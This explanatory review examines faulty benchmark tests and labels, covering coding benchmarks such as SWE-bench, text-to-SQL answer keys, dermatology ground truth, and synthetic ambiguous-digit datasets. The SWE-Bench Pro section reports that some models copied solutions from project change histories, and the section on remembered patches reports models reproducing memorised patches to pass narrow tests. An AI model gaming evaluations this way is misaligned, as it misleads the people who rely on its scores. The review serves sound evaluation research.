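The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI examined, not to the whole benchmark. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose these tasks because a model had failed them, and Guo's work on ImageNet showed how much this kind of selection raises the share of faulty items. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of all 500. If nobody could pass those 82 without knowing the missing details, and the other tests were all fair, a flawless programmer would score about 84%, compared with the 80.9% that the best model had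 already reached.

### When a model remembers the original patch

OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. They were worth 6.2 percentage points on the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. One of the tasks comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

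OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, to see what they remembered:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the number of a Django task, and produced details of the issue and the corrected line of code.
- Claude Opus 4.5 received a short description of a task, and quoted a comment from the original code word for word.
- GPT-5.2 received part of an issue about logins without a username, and recalled the two lines that the original patch had added.

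OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact patch, but the two lines are in the wrong place, where they would stop a login before Django had checked whether the username was stored under another name, such as "email". GPT-5.2 still recalled that the patch also covers missing passwords, which was not in the hint. These examples are good evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the solutions. They don't show which model benefited most, because OpenAI did not publish how often each model recalled a solution.

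Remembering the original patch is especially useful when tests are narrow. On a fair task, a capable model can work out a correct patch without having seen the original. If the tests require a name that the task doesn't state, the model has to guess or remember it. Suppose 16% of tasks have this fault. Model R writes a correct patch for 90% of all tasks and model S for 86%, but S also remembers the required name in half of the faulty tasks.

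| Condition | Score of R | Score of S |
|---|---|---|
| The issues state every requirement | 0.900 | 0.860 |
| 16% of tasks have an unstated requirement, and neither model remembers any | 0.756 | 0.722 |
| 16% of tasks have an unstated requirement, and S remembers half | 0.756 | 0.791 |

R stays ahead if only one of the two faults is present. With both, S overtakes it, although S is the worse programmer.

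Real rankings don't always change this much. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, found that 25 of the 98 graded tasks in the SWE-Milestone benchmark had a test that depends on a name or file path nobody could infer from the description. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one, but removing the affected tests left the leaderboard's ranking mostly unchanged. The tests still favoured models that reproduced the original names, and they shifted scores within individual projects.

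Ding also checked four other benchmarks. The problem affected at least a third of tasks in the benchmarks whose task descriptions came from release notes or a language model's summaries, but almost none in those where people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

Tests can also be too weak and accept wrong patches. The measured share of wrong patches depends on how thoroughly auditors check. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which an average of 7.8% of accepted patches were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) generated stronger tests for the same benchmark, which rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches, or about 20%. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), all of the top 30 submissions changed rank as a result. *SWE-Proof* (2026) puts the share of wrong patches at 26.8%.

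The higher estimates may count some correct patches as wrong, because stricter tests can also be too narrow. *SWE-ABS* had to revise or remove some of its new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because they were tied to details of the original patch. *SWE-Proof* overturned a patch if it and the original gave different results on a new test, but two correct patches can behave differently where the issue doesn't specify what should happen.

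*Longtail-SWE* (2026) isolates the effect of the tests by running the same patches against the old and repaired versions. In one task, three patches by Claude Opus 5.5 that met the task description failed the old tests but passed the repaired ones. In another task, the repaired tests rejected an incorrect patch that the old ones had accepted.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer Scale AI benchmark with 731 public tasks. Five months later, it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

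An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected each project's code and ran its tests several times over, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers judged each task and found 249, or 34.1%. The faults fall into four categories:

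- Overly strict tests require details of the code that the prompt does not specify.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce.
- Low-coverage tests let incomplete solutions pass.
- Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. In a task that The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes, the prompt asked for one space and the hidden test expected two.

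The engineers' judgements overlapped with the categories from the agent review in 74% of cases. The largest disagreement was over low coverage, which was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent review. The two reviews were not fully independent, because both covered only tasks that the filter had flagged, and the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so any faults there went uncounted.

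The 30% figure for SWE-Bench Pro is a share of all its tasks, and the comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is at least 16%. The 59.4% figure for Verified is not a share of all tasks, so it doesn't show that Pro is better.

Models had also been passing many of the broken tasks. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% to 34.1% of tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task would still have to pass broken tasks amounting to 8% to 14% of the benchmark to score 80.3%. Low-coverage tests were the main fault in too few tasks to account for all of these passes. On at least 4% to 5% of the benchmark, the best model apparently passed tests whose requirements the prompt did not properly describe.

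Some of these passes may be good guesses, but others probably came from memory or copying. Ganhotra notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic have added footnotes about memorisation to their SWE-Bench Pro scores. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark in June 2026 because some models had copied the solution from the project's record of past changes.

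### How far to trust the auditor

OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, and it stood to gain from the end of SWE-Bench Pro. In Artificial Analysis's ranking, OpenAI's programming tool Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. The Decoder reports that after Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it passed one of Anthropic's two leading entries.

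Other people had found similar faults, though. The day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark, the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. One task is to let users register without an email address, but its tests always supply one. Another involves a filter that should select values not in a list, but its tests require the wrong result because the original code had a bug. A commenter who had audited the whole benchmark estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

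SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, revises 102 tasks, or 14% of the total. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* reports that 75 of these had overly narrow tests. Since the revision started from only 119 publicly reported problems, the true share of flawed tasks is probably higher than 14%.

These results support OpenAI's view that a substantial share of the tasks are faulty, but they don't confirm its exact figure. Outsiders can't check that figure directly because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task. The commenter who audited the whole benchmark reported the faults to its maintainers and got no reply. Scale AI does not appear to have answered OpenAI's audit publicly.

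Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on any cleaner subset. In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, an AI agent follows instructions from experts to write tests that fit each submitted solution. This could allow for many correct patches, but the score also depends on how well the agent writes tests.

### Database questions with faulty reference answers

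Text-to-SQL benchmarks give a model a database and a question in English, and ask for a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. They run the model's query and a reference query and compare the results, so a query with different wording still counts as correct if it retrieves the same data. This avoids one cause of narrow tests, but it works only if the reference query is right and the question has one clear meaning.

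Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found that these conditions often don't hold. With help from an AI reviewer whose findings human experts checked, they found faults in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev, part of the popular BIRD benchmark. They also found faults in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries (62.8%).

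One BIRD question asks about pupils in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query also counts kindergarten. Another is ambiguous because it asks for the "Doctor's diagnosis", which could come from either of two tables. Counting ambiguous questions as errors raises the error rate. Jin and Zhu marked 78 of the faulty BIRD examples as ambiguous or unclear about the output. Even if those 78 had no other fault and were not counted as errors, 37% of the examples would still have an error.

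They then reviewed a random sample of 100 examples from BIRD's development set, the public set of 1,534 examples on which researchers compare systems, and corrected 48 of them. They reran 16 systems on the original and corrected versions of the sample. Twelve systems improved and four got worse, with relative changes in accuracy between −7% and +31%. The systems' ranking also changed a great deal.

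| System | Rank, original examples | Rank, corrected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%. In 12 examples it gained credit when Jin and Zhu corrected only the reference query, and in five of those the annotators had forgotten to exclude duplicates from a count. SFT CodeS-15B's score fell from 56% to 52%, partly because it had made the same mistake as the annotators in two examples. A model can therefore earn points here too by repeating an annotator's error, though two examples are weak evidence that this is common.

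The Spearman correlation between the original and corrected rankings was only 0.32. Like Kendall's tau, this measure is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With 16 systems the estimate is imprecise, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.7. Corrections to ImageNet and RVL-CDIP changed the rankings much less, but they affected a smaller share of the labels.

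Besides correcting the answer key, Jin and Zhu rewrote 19 questions and the background information for 17 examples, so the systems were sometimes answering a clearer question than before. Part of the change in ranking may reflect how well each system had interpreted the unclear questions.

### Agreement between BIRD's development and test sets

The official BIRD ranking uses a separate test set whose reference queries are secret, so outsiders can't check them for errors. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, looked for indirect evidence. They first reviewed 200 random examples from the development set by hand and found errors in 68. BIRD's team released a revised version in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 errors were still there.

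Zhou and colleagues covered the rest by having four language models write queries for every question. A program then compared these with the reference queries, taking into account which model was most reliable on each kind of query. After adjusting for the program's mistakes, they estimate that 37% of the revised development set is wrong, with a 95% interval from 30% to 43%. They estimate 27% for Spider, an older benchmark.

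They also calculated how far such errors could blur a ranking. If e of the N reference queries are wrong, and correcting each one could shift the gap between two systems as far as possible in either direction, the standard deviation of the total shift is at most

2·√e / N

With 564 wrong queries out of 1,534, this is 3.1 percentage points. By this measure, a lead of less than 5.1 points is not reliable, and the top system can't be distinguished from the next 20. Zhou and colleagues call this estimate cautious, because similar systems would tend to gain or lose on the same corrections.

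If the hidden test set were clean, small leads on the development set would often disappear on the test set. Zhou and colleagues calculated that Kendall's tau between the top 30 systems' rankings on the two sets would then be about 0.41, but it was 0.664. One explanation is that both sets contain the same kinds of annotation error, so systems that benefit from those errors on one set also benefit on the other.

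The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The expected value of 0.41 depends on the same cautious estimate of the noise. If the noise is smaller than estimated, the two rankings should agree more closely even with a clean test set. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

Jin and Zhu's results make it more plausible that agreement between two sets can come from shared errors. Before correction, the ranking on their 100 examples had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set. The correlation mostly disappeared when they corrected the examples, although one that high would normally suggest that the ranking is trustworthy.

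## Skin diagnosis: scoring against several plausible conditions

Different skin conditions can look alike, so looking again at a photograph of a rash may not settle the diagnosis, whereas a reviewer can often repair a faulty database query by rereading the question. A doctor in a clinic could feel the skin, order tests or take a biopsy (a tissue sample examined under a microscope). Such tests are too invasive and expensive to run on every case in a dataset, so benchmark builders usually rely on dermatologists' opinions of the photographs.

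Dermatologists often give a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain what they see, with the most likely first. A benchmark that stores only the top condition discards both the uncertainty each doctor expresses in their list and the further uncertainty shown by differences between doctors' lists.

### From ranked lists to plausibilities

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced a dataset of this kind in *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*. It has 16,225 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, with photographs that medical assistants took on ordinary digital cameras. At least three dermatologists reviewed each case, and their answers cover 419 conditions. The dermatologists also rated their confidence in each condition, but doctors may use such ratings differently, so the researchers kept only the order in which each dermatologist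 ranked the conditions, including ties.

To combine the lists, Liu and colleagues gave a condition a weight of 1 for each first place, 1/2 for each second place and 1/3 for each third. Tied conditions share the weight of their rank. The plausibility of a condition is then

λₖ = (total weight of condition k) / (total weight of all conditions)

The plausibilities add up to 1, like the vote shares for sentence pairs, but they also use each doctor's second and third choices.

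*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) includes a case that shows how much a single top label can leave out. Six dermatologists looked at a photograph of a small growth. The plausibility weights were 0.33 for haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and 0.27 for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The stored label would be haemangioma, although five of the six dermatologists had listed melanoma and only four had listed haemangioma.

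### Uncertainty-adjusted accuracy

Six other dermatologists might have put melanoma on top. Stutz and colleagues therefore replace the single set of plausibilities with many possible sets, which they draw from a statistical model. They use two such models:

- The first draws from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over shares that add up to 1, centred on the inverse-rank plausibilities. Its reliability parameter γ acts like a number of annotators, so a higher γ keeps the draws closer to the centre.
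- The second, the Plackett–Luce model, assumes that each doctor picks conditions one at a time, with probabilities proportional to the plausibilities of those still unpicked. An algorithm then works backwards from the lists to the plausibilities that could have produced them.

For each case, they draw 1,000 sets of plausibilities and check how often the condition on top appears in the classifier's answer:

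uncertainty-adjusted accuracy = average over cases of P(the most plausible condition is in the classifier's list)

In the haemangioma case, one classifier listed haemangioma and two kinds of mole. It scored full credit under the old rule, but 0.52 under the Dirichlet model and 0.70 under Plackett–Luce. Another classifier listed haemangioma, melanoma and one kind of mole, and scored 0.99 under the Dirichlet model and 1 under Plackett–Luce.

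A smaller invented case shows the whole calculation. Three experts consider eczema, psoriasis, ringworm and lichen planus:

- Expert 1 lists eczema, then psoriasis.
- Expert 2 lists psoriasis, then ringworm.
- Expert 3 lists eczema, then lichen planus.

Eczema gets a weight of 1 + 1 = 2, psoriasis 1/2 + 1 = 1.5, and the other two conditions 0.5 each. Dividing by the total of 4.5 gives plausibilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.11 and 0.11. With γ = 9, the Dirichlet distribution has parameters 4, 3, 1 and 1. Eczema ranks first in 62% of draws, psoriasis in 32%, and the other two in 3% each.

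Classifier G answers "eczema, then ringworm", and classifier H answers "psoriasis, then eczema".

| Scoring rule | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is the single top label | 1 | 0 |
| Single top label is among the two answers | 1 | 1 |
| First answer, uncertainty-adjusted | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Two answers, uncertainty-adjusted | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Two answers are exactly the top two conditions, uncertainty-adjusted | 0.09 | 0.74 |

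G scores higher on first answers, though by less once the score allows for uncertainty. On lists of two, H scores higher because psoriasis is a much better second suggestion than ringworm.

The rule in the last row, which Stutz and colleagues call set accuracy, is needed because adding annotators would not make this case less ambiguous. If a thousand experts gave lists in the same proportions, eczema would almost certainly be on top in every draw. H's first answer would score 0 again, although psoriasis would be as plausible as before.

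### What happened to the classifiers

Stutz and colleagues used these scores to evaluate four classifiers, chosen at random from a pool of 30, on 1,939 test cases. In at least a quarter of the cases, no condition reliably ranked first. The single-label scores were typically too high, and a classifier's accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points between the best and worst of the 1,000 draws.

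Set accuracy was far lower than ordinary accuracy, and it changed the order of the classifiers. Some of the drop is inevitable, because matching all of the top two or three conditions is harder than including the first. But accuracy fell by more than the experts' certainty did, so ambiguous labels don't fully explain the drop. The developers had also chosen the final version of each classifier by its accuracy on the single top label, so they had little reason to favour versions with good second and third suggestions. Four classifiers are too few to estimate how often the order would change.

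The results also depend on choices that the data can't settle. Nobody knows the right value of γ, so Stutz and colleagues report scores for a range of values. The two models largely agreed on which cases were uncertain (a correlation of 0.9) but could differ a lot on individual cases. In an informal review of very uncertain cases, two dermatologists attributed most of the disagreement among annotators to missing information or inconclusive photographs, and only a little to mistakes.

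Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk made the labels more certain, but many cases still had evidence for more than one risk level. This is a problem for the common practice of reporting accuracy on high-risk cases, because it is unclear which cases those are.

The public *Dermatology ddx dataset* (2024) contains the experts' lists and the classifiers' predictions for 1,947 cases, but not the photographs. Outsiders can try other ways of combining the lists, but they can't ask new dermatologists for their opinions without the photographs.

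### Lists built to contain the answer

If several conditions are plausible, a classifier could return all of them, but it needs a rule for where to stop. Conformal prediction provides one. It builds a list of labels that contains the true label at a chosen rate, called the coverage, written 1 − α. A common version has three steps:

1. Take n labelled calibration cases that the classifier did not train on, and record the probability it gave to each case's label.
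2. Sort these probabilities from lowest to highest, and use the one in position α(n + 1), rounded down, as a threshold.
3. For a new case, list every label whose probability is at least the threshold.

The guarantee holds no matter how poor the classifier is, as long as the new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. A poor classifier needs longer lists to meet it. But the guarantee applies only to the kind of label used for calibration.

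*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) examines what goes wrong when those labels come from a vote. Suppose every case is like the invented one above, and the classifier's probabilities equal the plausibilities. The voted label is always eczema, so every recorded probability is 0.44, and so is the threshold. Every list therefore contains only eczema. The lists always include the voted label but cover only 44% of the plausibility.

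Drawing the calibration labels at random in proportion to the plausibilities fixes this. About 44% of the labels are then eczema, 33% psoriasis and 22% one of the other two. For a target of 73%, the threshold falls to 0.33. Each list now contains eczema and psoriasis, which together cover 78%.

The same thing happened with the real cases when Stutz and colleagues calibrated on voted labels. Their target was 73%, but the lists covered an average of only 62% of the plausibility. One list left out melanoma, although experts had named it. With sampled labels, coverage reached the target, but the average list grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. Longer lists are less useful to a doctor, but the shorter ones understated the uncertainty.

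Drawing one label per case keeps the full coverage guarantee of 1 − α, but the results vary with the random draw. Drawing several labels reduces this variation, but the repeated cases are no longer independent, so the proof guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α. For a target of 73%, the guarantee drops to 46%, although coverage in the experiments stayed close to the target. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) restores the 1 − α guarantee with several labels by replacing the statistic that the method averages.

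The guarantee is also an average over all cases. The lists may always be right for clear cases and often wrong for ambiguous ones, so 73% coverage does not mean that a particular patient's list has a 73% chance of being right.

### Expected accuracy and certainty bands

Ambiguous cases also make it harder to tell a good classifier from a bad one. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, explain this with the analogy of a biased coin. If a share p of experts choose the majority label for an item, another expert who answers like the rest will match it with probability p, so that expert's expected accuracy on such items is p.

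When p is 0.6, an expert has only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of getting at least 80 out of 100 items right. When p is 0.9, the chance is 99%. Someone who flips a fair coin between two labels averages 50% in both cases, so the expert's average lead is 40 points when p is 0.9 but only 10 points when p is 0.6. On 100 items, the standard error of the 10-point lead is about 7 points, so the person flipping the coin will sometimes outscore the expert.

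A model that has learned to predict the majority label can have an accuracy above p. Elangovan and colleagues say that any classifier's accuracy should be in line with p, but this is true only of a classifier that answers like a typical expert.

They recommend scoring items in separate certainty bands, according to how many experts agreed on the label. They tested this on 500 chest X-rays labelled by the majority vote of five radiologists. Three other radiologists and several AI models judged the same images. The table gives results for an enlarged heart and for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. F1 combines the share of true findings that a reader detects with the share of reported findings that are true. A perfect score is 1.

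| Finding | Radiologists agreeing | X-rays (with the finding) | F1, Gemini 3 | F1, radiologists | Accuracy, Gemini 3 (%) | Accuracy, radiologists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 3 of 5 | 142 (72) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 63 | 66 |
| Enlarged heart | 4 of 5 | 196 (73) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 72 | 79 |
| Enlarged heart | 5 of 5 | 162 (6) | 0.35 | 0.70 | 91 | 98 |
| Enlarged heart | All | 500 (151) | 0.66 | 0.68 | 75 | 81 |
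| Support devices | 3 of 5 | 50 (29) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 62 | 67 |
| Support devices | 4 of 5 | 105 (74) | 0.86 | 0.93 | 77 | 90 |
| Support devices | 5 of 5 | 345 (158) | 0.76 | 0.98 | 72 | 98 |
| Support devices | All | 500 (261) | 0.78 | 0.93 | 72 | 93 |

The paper emphasises the results for enlarged hearts, where Gemini 3 trails the radiologists by only 0.02 in F1 overall but by 0.35 on the X-rays where all five agreed. Only six of those X-rays show an enlarged heart, though, and the accuracy gap where all five agreed is 7 points, the same as in the middle band of agreement. The results for support devices are better evidence. Gemini 3 trails by 26 points of accuracy on the 345 X-rays where the radiologists were unanimous, but by only 5 on those where they split three to two.

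Uncertain items can also reverse the ranking of two models. The older Gemini 2.5 seemed better than Gemini 3 on the three-to-two splits, but Gemini 3 was ahead on the unanimous X-rays.

Elangovan and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 200,000 mammograms, but that evidence is weaker because no independent doctor had read the images. The researchers simulated one by picking at random from the labels used to make the answer key, so when the original doctors agreed, the simulated doctor was bound to score 100%.

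A drawback of certainty bands is that unanimous cases tend to be the easy ones, so a high score on them does not show that a model can help with the difficult cases, where a doctor most needs a second opinion. The size and composition of each band also matter, so Elangovan and colleagues want every report to state them.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares each model with one dermatologist at a time, which requires three separate lists of diagnoses per case. The researchers could reconstruct these lists for only 78 of the original 318 cases, and those 78 were more ambiguous than the 240 they excluded. If Elangovan and colleagues are right about ambiguous cases, this selection will make a model and a dermatologist look more alike than they would on all 318.

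### When experts agree on the wrong condition

All these methods treat expert opinion as the standard, but experts can agree and still be wrong. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) is about skin images where this happens. Suppose five dermatologists all call a growth a harmless mole, but it is a melanoma. "Mole" then has a plausibility of 1, and the case falls in the highest certainty band. Every rule above gives full credit to a classifier that answers "mole" and none to one that answers "melanoma". Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that even an unlimited number of annotators may not yield the true probabilities.

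A biopsy provides evidence that a photograph lacks, but pathologists who examine the tissue also disagree. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), eight expert pathologists reviewed 792 growths that doctors had suspected were melanoma. All eight agreed on 53.5% of them, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. All eight agreed on only 10 of the 73 melanomas that had not yet invaded deeper tissue.

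The panel's diagnosis differed from the local pathologist's in 14.9% of cases and from the dermatologist's in 33.5%. This suggests that diagnosis from tissue is more reliable than diagnosis from the skin's appearance, although a panel of pathologists may share some errors with other pathologists. Even with tissue, some diagnoses remain uncertain. *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens* used the votes of six specialists to tell two kinds of skin growth apart, and left evenly split cases out of its accuracy for each class because the correct diagnosis was unclear.

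Doctors also take biopsies mainly when something looks suspicious, so a test set of biopsied cases would contain few ordinary rashes. Follow-up can help diagnose those rashes. If a rash clears after antifungal treatment, ringworm becomes more likely, though some rashes clear without treatment.

Even a modest number of confirmed diagnoses could show whether the plausibilities are realistic. If they are, about 44% of the cases where eczema has a plausibility of 0.44 should turn out to be eczema. The inverse-rank method does not ensure this, because its weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 are a convention, not an estimate of how often a doctor's first, second and third choices are right.

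## Inputs made ambiguous on purpose, with the plausible labels recorded

Researchers can choose the plausible labels first and build an input to fit them, instead of inferring the labels of an existing input from votes or ranked lists. For example, they can use a program to blend a handwritten 3 with an 8 until the result could be either, then record both digits as plausible labels without asking anyone. This works only if the blend still looks like a digit and people see both the 3 and the 8 in it.

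Ordinary test sets contain few ambiguous images. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) inspected by eye the 300 of MNIST's 10,000 test images that a standard classifier was least certain about, and found only 18 that might be ambiguous. The rest included scrawls that are not digits and digits that are clear despite the classifier's uncertainty.

### Ambiguous-MNIST

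Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, built an early set of this kind, Ambiguous-MNIST. They wanted to know whether a model can distinguish two reasons for being unsure: the input may be ambiguous, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. They used an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder redraws the image from that list. The procedure had four steps:

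1. They encoded two different MNIST digits, mixed the two lists of numbers and decoded the mixture into a new image.
2. Several networks trained on MNIST gave each new image a probability for every digit, and the researchers drew its labels at random from these probabilities.
3. They removed "junk" images on which the networks disagreed with each other.
4. They selected from the remaining images, class by class, to keep a wide range of uncertainty.

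The third step uses mutual information, which compares two entropies (H):

MI = H(average of the networks' probabilities) − average of H(each network's probabilities)

Suppose two networks each give 3 and 8 a probability of 0.5. Both terms are then 0.69 and MI is 0, and the image probably has features of both digits. If one network is instead certain of 3 and the other is certain of 8, the average prediction is the same, but the second term is 0 and MI is 0.69. The networks are then probably guessing about something unfamiliar, so the filter removes the image.

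The labels in Ambiguous-MNIST are therefore still estimates, made by networks instead of people. Weiss and colleagues report that 37% of its supposedly ambiguous images have unambiguous labels. They also object that filtering images by one measure of uncertainty may make their ambiguity unusually easy to detect with similar measures and unusually hard to detect with different ones.

### One autoencoder for each pair of classes

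Weiss and colleagues instead derive the labels from how they made each image. They built one set from MNIST and one from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. For each pair of classes, they trained separate autoencoders on images from only those two classes. An autoencoder trained on all ten digits could turn a mixture of 0 and 7 into a plain 4, because the path from 0 to 7 may run through the 4s.

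The training also pushes the two classes into separate clusters. In the paper's example, one class is centred at −3 on the horizontal axis and the other at +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A point from the gap between them decodes into an image with features of both classes. Another network, the discriminator, estimates how well the point fits each cluster. These two estimates are scaled to add up to 1 and become the label probabilities. The dataset's card, *Fashion-Mnist-Ambiguous* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022), gives an example image with probabilities of 0.54 for pullover and 0.46 for shirt.

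With the clusters in the example, a perfect discriminator would give the left-hand class the probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(6z))

at horizontal position z. This falls from 0.62 at z = −0.08 to 0.38 at z = 0.08, a tiny step in a gap six units wide. With wider clusters, the same step would change the probability much less. The stored probability thus depends on how the researchers set up the clusters, and nothing guarantees that 54 out of 100 people would call the picture a pullover.

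Each test set has 10,000 images, all with two probabilities that differ by at most 0.25. Weiss and colleagues call an image ambiguous if more than one class has a probability above zero, and invalid if no class does. They rely mainly on the way the images are constructed to avoid invalid ones, and they also checked 300 random images from each set by eye. Few of the digits were bad. One was a clear 0 with a faint line through it, which the discriminator had taken for a 1.

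The clothing pictures are less convincing. Most pairs of Fashion-MNIST classes could not be confused in reality, so many pictures look like one item laid over another, such as a shoe over a bag. The dataset's card warns that the pictures do not resemble real photographs.

### Recognising both candidates or merely being unsure

Because both plausible labels are recorded, researchers can check whether a model's two most probable classes match them. Weiss and colleagues call this measure top-pair accuracy. They compared networks trained only on ordinary images with networks also trained on ambiguous ones. The table shows their results on ambiguous images, averaged over four architectures.

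| Test set | Training images | More probable label ranked first (%) | That label in the top two (%) | Top two are the recorded pair (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary and ambiguous | 53 | 98 | 95 | 1.22 |
| MNIST | Ordinary only | 42 | 64 | 32 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary and ambiguous | 51 | 94 | 87 | 1.33 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary only | 32 | 49 | 14 | 1.05 |

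On the clothing pictures, both kinds of network gave uncertain predictions, with average entropies of 1.33 and 1.05, so they would have looked similar on entropy alone. But the first kind picked the recorded pair of classes 87% of the time and the second only 14%. Picking two classes at random would give the right pair about 2% of the time.

Even the better networks did not match the recorded labels exactly. If a model divides all its probability between two classes, the entropy is at most 0.69 in nats, or 1 in bits. These networks had an average entropy of 1.22, so they also gave some probability to other digits.

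The high top-pair scores show generalisation to new images from the same generator, since these networks had trained on 20,000 of its images. The other networks' low scores are harder to interpret. Those networks may have failed to recognise the candidates because the images look strange, rather than because they can't handle ambiguity.

Weiss and colleagues also used the sets to compare 16 methods of flagging inputs that a classifier may get wrong, scoring each method from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is chance. The entropy of a digit classifier's probabilities separated ambiguous digits from ordinary ones almost perfectly (0.97), but was worse at detecting pictures of clothing, which are invalid inputs for that classifier (0.79). Measuring how badly an autoencoder redraws the image worked better for clothing (1.00) than for ambiguous digits (0.62). Mukhoti and colleagues therefore recommend first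 checking whether the network's internal description of an image resembles those of its training images, and treating high entropy as a sign of ambiguity only if it does.

### What people see in the constructed digits

In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) chose 2,484 images from Ambiguous-MNIST, ranging from easy to hard. About six people judged each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. The researchers turned each person's answers into probabilities and averaged them. They did not use the digits of Weiss and colleagues because most looked like two half-strength digits on top of each other rather than ambiguous handwriting.

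The annotators disagreed on 81% of the images, so the construction did produce ambiguity. But their most common answer differed from the most probable synthetic label on about a third of them. For a sample of ordinary MNIST digits, also chosen to include hard cases, the most common answer differed from the stored label on only 3%.

Pavlovic and colleagues then trained three small networks on the synthetic labels and scored each one twice on the same test images, once against the synthetic labels and once against the annotators' most common answers. The last column gives the scores of networks of the same design trained on the human label distributions.

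| Network | Images | Synthetic training, synthetic key (%) | Synthetic training, human key (%) | Human training, human key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Annotators disagreed | 77.1 | 53.9 | 59.8 |
| Two hidden layers | Annotators disagreed | 80.0 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| LeNet | Annotators disagreed | 88.0 | 56.3 | 65.1 |
| One hidden layer | Annotators agreed | 74.6 | 69.6 | 89.6 |
| Two hidden layers | Annotators agreed | 82.5 | 75.0 | 91.0 |
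| LeNet | Annotators agreed | 89.6 | 77.7 | 96.5 |

The paper's main text reports that single-label accuracy drops by about 23 to 32% when the answer key changes. These figures are percentage points, and they apply only to images on which the annotators disagreed. On those images, networks trained on human labels scored only 6 to 9 points higher against the human key than synthetically trained networks did, so most of the drop comes from switching to a key that was hard for every network to predict.

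The human key also differs from the synthetic one because of who happened to vote. If an image's synthetic probabilities of 0.54 and 0.46 were exactly right and six people voted, the less probable label would still win about 43% of the time, with ties broken at random. When the human label for such an image differs from the synthetic one, that is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities were wrong.

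The images on which all six people agreed are better evidence, because six people would rarely agree on an evenly balanced image. LeNet lost 12 points on these images when the key changed, so the most probable label must have changed for at least 12% of them. Synthetic training was also much more harmful on these images, lowering the networks' scores against the human key by 16 to 20 points.

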